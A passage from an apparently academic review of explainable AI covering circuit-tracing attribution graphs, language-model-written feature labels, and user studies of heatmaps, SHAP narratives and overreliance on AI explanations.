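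Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features and a group labelled "say a capital" both promote a group labelled "say Austin", which promotes the answer.

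We can turn the graph into a sentence by following the strongest path and writing one clause for each connection: "The mention of Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for naming a capital, led to the answer 'Austin'." But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The sentence should add "Dallas also supported this answer directly", because otherwise readers will assume that the model relied entirely on the route through Texas.

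### What interventions confirmed

The graph describes a replacement for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", its answers were no longer capitals.

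Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the labels, because they predicted the specific new answer, not just that the answer would change.

Such checks are necessary because a graph whose connections add up correctly can still be wrong about the model. *Circuit Tracing* reports that its largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The error nodes correct this mismatch for a given prompt, but the replacement may still reach the answer in a different way. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar check to the image generator FLUX.1, removing one feature at a time from the original generator and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. The agreement is comparable to that reported for language models.

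Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. CP-LRP has the same limitation. The labels can also oversimplify the features. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph about the sport that Michael Jordan played, the group for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

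### Labels written by language models

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder and computes relevance with a variant of LRP. For each neuron, it records which words of the prompt activated it and which possible answers it raised or lowered. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so it rarely puts neurons with opposite effects together. Finally, a language model writes one label for each group's inputs and another for its effects.

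On eight groups from the Dallas question, the language model's labels for inputs had an average correlation of 0.774, about the same as an expert's labels (0.779). Its labels for effects scored 0.812, against 0.648 for the expert's. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers generated 20 labels for each group and kept the one with the highest score.

The interventions are more convincing. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the group for capital cities, the top answer became "Texas" (93.4%), as if the model had stopped after the first step.

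A second experiment shows how a label can mislead. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. They found a group of neurons that the software had labelled "medication safety deflection". When they switched this group off, the rate fell to 0%, although the label suggests it should have risen. The label does fit another result, since prompts in which the group was more relevant tended to produce harmful advice less often. Without the intervention, a text based on the label would have described the group as a safeguard, when the harmful answers in fact depended on it.

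Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature, then uses the descriptions to group the features. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The researchers tested the method on a small model, Gemma-2-2B, with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of the questions, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely, even for questions the model had originally got wrong.

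The method did less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to describe how the model calculates. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Labeling every feature on these paths "numbers" would be correct, but a sentence built from that label could not explain the answer. GPT-5 mini grouped the features without information about their position in the prompt or their connections in the graph, which are what distinguish them in sums like this one.

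## Testing whether readers understand the explanation

Researchers test whether people understand an explanation by giving them a task that is easier if they understand it. The choice of task matters because readers of the same explanation can do well on one task and badly on another.

### Four kinds of test

Most studies use one or more of these tests:

- *Prediction:* The reader guesses the network's output, which measures simulatability. In a harder version, the reader predicts how the output would change if an input changed.
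- *Error detection:* The reader also sees the output and judges whether the network got it right.
- *Decision:* The reader makes a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, with the network's output as advice.
- *Rating:* The reader says how clear, helpful or trustworthy the explanation seems.

A decision test needs more than one measure. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two. *Agreement* is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. *Recovery* is how often they reject the AI's answer and find the right one when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of the cases, people's accuracy is

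accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery

Suppose a network is right about 60% of loan applications. Without an explanation, people follow it in 70% of the cases where it is right (agreement) and correct it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong (recovery), so their accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. An explanation leads them to follow the network more often, which raises agreement to 80% and lowers recovery to 25%. Accuracy is still 58%, so it does not show that people now correct fewer of the network's errors. Following an AI even when it is wrong is called *overreliance*.

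Some experiments also record what people would have decided on their own. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants first make their own prediction. They then see the predictions of several models, with explanations that a language model wrote from the top three SHAP features, and make a final decision. The difference between their first prediction and their final decision shows how much the advice changed their judgment.

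### Why ratings alone mislead

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026) asked 12 cardiologists about heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. These ratings do not show whether the cardiologists would have noticed a wrong report.

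People also tend to approve of explanations that match what they already believe. One clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked a SHAP chart because it ranked a blood marker, NT-proBNP, as most relevant, matching the clinician's own first guess. The clinician would presumably have liked the chart just as much if it had ranked the marker first by mistake.

People can feel that an explanation helps them understand a model even when they find it hard to use. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that lets users choose which parts of a text receive a relevance score. Four novices rated it 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use but 6.3 for helping them understand the language model. Six people with machine learning experience rated it 5.8 for helping them understand the model. The survey recorded participants' impressions but did not test what they had learned.

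Readers cannot rate some properties of an explanation. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares two kinds of text written from SHAP values. The researchers dropped the question of whether a text named the most relevant features, because participants never saw the features removed earlier. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of credit decisions with 316 participants, measured how accurately people understood feature importance separately from how easy they found it to understand.

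### Label words that give the answer away

Readers can pass a prediction test without learning anything about the network if the explanation reveals the answer, a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose readers must guess how a network classified a news article, and the explanation begins "The network chose Business because of the words 'oil' and 'supply'." They can guess correctly by repeating the label in the explanation.

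Words like "finance" or "the economy" would reveal the label even after the label itself is deleted, so Feldhus and colleagues compiled a list of such expressions for each news topic and replaced them with a neutral placeholder. But a text can still reveal the label without using any word on the list. In one text from their study, GPT-3.5 wrote that the reviewer "enjoyed these aspects of the movie", which makes it obvious that the predicted label was positive.

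Leakage is a greater risk with a language model than with a template, because the prompt usually contains the label and the model can write the whole text to fit it. To measure the leak, a developer could have the model write a second text from the input and the label, without the attribution. If readers predict the output equally well from both texts, the attribution did not help them. The test also needs a group that sees no explanation, since people can often guess the output from the input alone.

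### An early comparison of heatmaps, templates and GPT-3.5

Feldhus and colleagues ran such a prediction test in 2023. They used integrated gradients to explain the outputs of BERT, a transformer, for 80 short film reviews and 120 news items on four topics. They deliberately included many that BERT had got wrong (20 reviews and 56 news items).

The ten participants had degrees in computational linguistics but little or no experience with explanation methods. Each saw 340 explanations beside the original texts. For each one, they guessed BERT's label and rated the explanation from 1 to 7 for helpfulness and ease of understanding. The explanations were heatmaps, template texts filled in by the phrase searches described earlier, and texts written by GPT-3.5. The explanations for the reviews also included a version with words highlighted by a separately trained model.

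| | Heatmap | Highlighted words | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: correct guesses | 90.75% | 85.94% | 87.5% | 94.06% |
| Reviews that BERT got wrong: correct guesses | 74.49% | 58.43% | 63.90% | 84.65% |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 79.83% | – | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| News that BERT got wrong: correct guesses | 70.17% | – | 69.37% | 64.53% |
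| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

No group saw the texts without an explanation, but we can estimate a baseline. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would match BERT on 75% of the reviews, 53% of the news items, and none of the cases that BERT got wrong. Readers did much better than this with every format, so they learned something about BERT's output from the explanations.

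GPT-3.5 had the highest ratings for both kinds of text but the lowest share of correct guesses on the news items. A clear lead in the ratings therefore need not mean better predictions, though the difference of about two points is too small, with ten readers, to prove that the texts were worse than heatmaps. Even for news items where the readers guessed wrong, they gave the GPT-3.5 texts 5.10 out of 7 for ease of understanding.

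The same texts contained errors that this test could not detect. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative relevances correctly in 100% of the news items but only 72.5% of the reviews, where it often confused a negative relevance with a negative opinion of the film. A text with this mistake can still point to the right label, and its readers then guess correctly while misunderstanding the reasons. Changing "good premise" to "bad premise", the mistake mentioned at the start, could have the same effect if BERT classified the review as negative.

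GPT-3.5 questioned BERT's label without being asked for 11 of the 20 misclassified reviews and 13 of the 56 misclassified news items, but hardly ever when BERT was right. This could help readers spot errors, but these doubts must come from GPT-3.5's own reading of the text, because an attribution contains no information about the true label. In a final questionnaire, eight participants rated the GPT-3.5 texts a neutral 3 out of 5 for helping them detect wrong predictions and the templates 2.63.

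T5, the language model from the earlier test of templates, guessed BERT's label from the GPT-3.5 texts for only 81% of the reviews and 69% of the news items, compared with 94% and 92% from templates. This reverses the human result for reviews, but the comparison may be unfair because T5 seems to have read the GPT-3.5 texts only for the study's unusually difficult cases. The GPT-3.5 percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 80 and 120, while the template percentages do not.

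### How people misread heatmaps over words

Heatmaps leave less room for invention than text written by a language model, but people misread them too. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded a random depth of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Because the shades were random, any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of the shade had to come from the readers or the display.

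There is no correct answer to such a question. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to estimate how much each property of a word changed its rating when the shade stayed the same. Shade had by far the largest effect, so people did read the heatmap. But several other properties also mattered:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to a length of about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
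- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important, as they would be to a person judging the review.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would be important. The participant was rating their own reasoning as well as the model's.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and session time. A third study, with 60 people, used real integrated gradients and again found an effect of word length. It also tested two remedies. Bar charts, in which every word gets a bar of the same width, removed the effect of word length but few of the other distortions. Adjusting the shades to cancel the predicted errors stopped the ratings from rising over time but introduced a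 new distortion related to word length.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that how important a word seems also depends on the shading of its neighbours. They analysed ratings of words in Wikipedia sentences from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP values. With random shades, a deeply shaded neighbour made a word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New" before "York", and less important if they did not. With SHAP values, neighbours also distorted the ratings, but in a different pattern, so a designer cannot correct for the distortion with one fixed rule.

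An explanation written as a sentence can avoid some of these problems. It has no coloured area, and it can give "New York" a single relevance, the sum of the two words' relevances. It is less certain to overcome readers' beliefs. Someone who discounts a red full stop may also discount the statement "The full stop was the most important part of this sentence," and neither study tested explanations of this kind.

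### Text, chart or both

Direct comparisons mostly favour adding text, although several rely on ratings. Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, ran a web survey about a fuzzy classifier for leaves. The results supported their hypothesis that people find the classifier's decisions easier to understand when a text describes how the rules led to them. An expert wrote these texts by hand, so the survey is only weak evidence about the benefits of text written by software.

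*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) tested understanding more directly. Lay participants answered each question twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story written by a language model from the SHAP values. One question asked them to pick the statement that matched the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and that their objective understanding tended to improve greatly. However, it reports that the stories did not affect whether users' own decisions agreed with the AI's.

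The best combination of chart and text depends on the reader. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a SHAP chart alone, the chart with general text, and the chart with text adapted to the user and the subject. By their own ratings, laypeople benefited most from the adapted text, and some valued having it in their native language. Doctors preferred short, focused texts.

Converting a chart to text can lose some of the chart's advantages. Many of the clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the bars and colours of SHAP charts for giving a quick overview. But several did not understand the axis labels or units until someone explained them, and some wanted to see the normal range of each measurement. A sentence under the chart could give the explanation and the normal ranges. Readers may also find it easier to look up a particular input in a table or chart than in text, as Forrest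 and colleagues' survey about a refused loan suggests.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Understanding an explanation should help people decide when to follow an AI. The evidence for this is mixed, and the largest recent experiment found no gain. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

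The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's accuracy, accounting for less than 1% of the variation not due to other factors (partial η² = 0.009). It did affect how often people followed the AI (partial η² = 0.03), and people who saw the neutral explanation followed it significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Much of the increase appeared to come from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. Among people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% to 24% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but this difference was not significant.

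Cohen and colleagues found a similar result for visual puzzles and the opposite for logic questions. In their first experiment, 27 people solved puzzles that required finding a missing picture. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text by a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

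In the next two experiments, each person saw only one form of support, and Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and support | Agreement when the AI is right | Recovery when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer and text | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
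| Logic, answer and text | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, answer and expert's text | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

One hundred people did the puzzles, and no form of support led to significantly higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone. Recovery was lowest with the text, although the differences between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

Eighty people answered the logic questions, which came from a law school admission test. The language model's text raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, more than people could have achieved by always following the AI. The chance that a random person with this text outscored a random person from another group was at least 70 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse, which is a large effect (Cliff's δ of 0.70 to 0.74). Even so, people with the text left more than half of the AI's errors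 uncorrected.

The texts in both tasks were a language model's own reasons, not verbalised attributions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. Readers can check each step of an argument against a logic question, which probably explains part of the difference in results. They cannot check a sentence like "Debt lowered the score" against the applicant's record, because it is a claim about the network. The success with logic questions is therefore weak evidence that verbalised attributions would help in the same way.

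*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) comes closer to this case by comparing a dashboard of standard explanation methods with a conversational assistant offering the same kind of explanations. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Adding language model agents increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do.

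### Faithful texts about unreliable predictions

An explanation can encourage misplaced trust even when it reports the attribution correctly. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote from SHAP values. The SHAP values explained forecasts of weekly electricity use from their earlier study, all made by a set of decision trees. The same two language models, rather than people, acted as readers and answered 2,730 questions. Unless marked otherwise in the table, they saw the SHAP values both with and without the narrative.

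| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error, first experiment | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without their narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
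| Recognise a forecast from manipulated data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences is significant. The first two rows also show roughly how noisy the scores are, because readers without the narrative had the same information in both experiments but scored 41.7% in one and 45.0% in the other. The experiments are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but they provide no good evidence of one.

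The second experiment included a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. With the placebo, the readers were correct 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the right narrative and 3.81 for none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever its content. This is plausible, but the effect is small, and the increase in confidence with the right narrative was not significant in the first experiment.

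The last row is the most worrying. After adjusting for differences between weeks, the odds of catching an unreliable forecast were 3.1 times as high without the narrative. The researchers created these forecasts by making past consumption look unusually low in the cold season and unusually high in the warm season. The narratives accurately described the SHAP values for these false figures but included no warning that the figures made no sense. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before the narrative whenever an input is unlike the training data.

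The results agree with the overreliance that He and Aishwarya, and Marusich and colleagues, observed in people. But people may react differently from language models, so the 15% figure should not be taken as an estimate for human readers.

### Designing a test for attribution texts

A developer who wants to test a loan explanation can combine the best parts of these experiments. Four groups of readers see the same applications and outputs, with different texts:

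1. no explanation;
2. a text that reports the attribution correctly;
3. the same text with one sign reversed;
4. a correct text about another applicant.

The applications should include some that the network got wrong and some with unusual data. Readers should first decide whether to accept the network's output and say how confident they are. They should then answer a question about the comparison in the explanation, such as "Would the same applicant with no debt have scored higher or lower?" A question about further changes in debt would be unfair, because an attribution may not contain the answer.

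If the second group does no better than the fourth, the text's content made no difference. If the third group confidently gives the wrong answer about debt, they understood and believed the text, so better wording would not help them. The remedy is to check the signs before anyone reads the text. The third group's version is important because readers may not notice the error. Pratama and Tseng judged that their credit narrative "would pass casual review" despite its three reversed signs.

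The groups must also be large enough to detect a difference between them. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 290 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 70% to 80%. If each person answers several questions, the study needs more answers in total, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.
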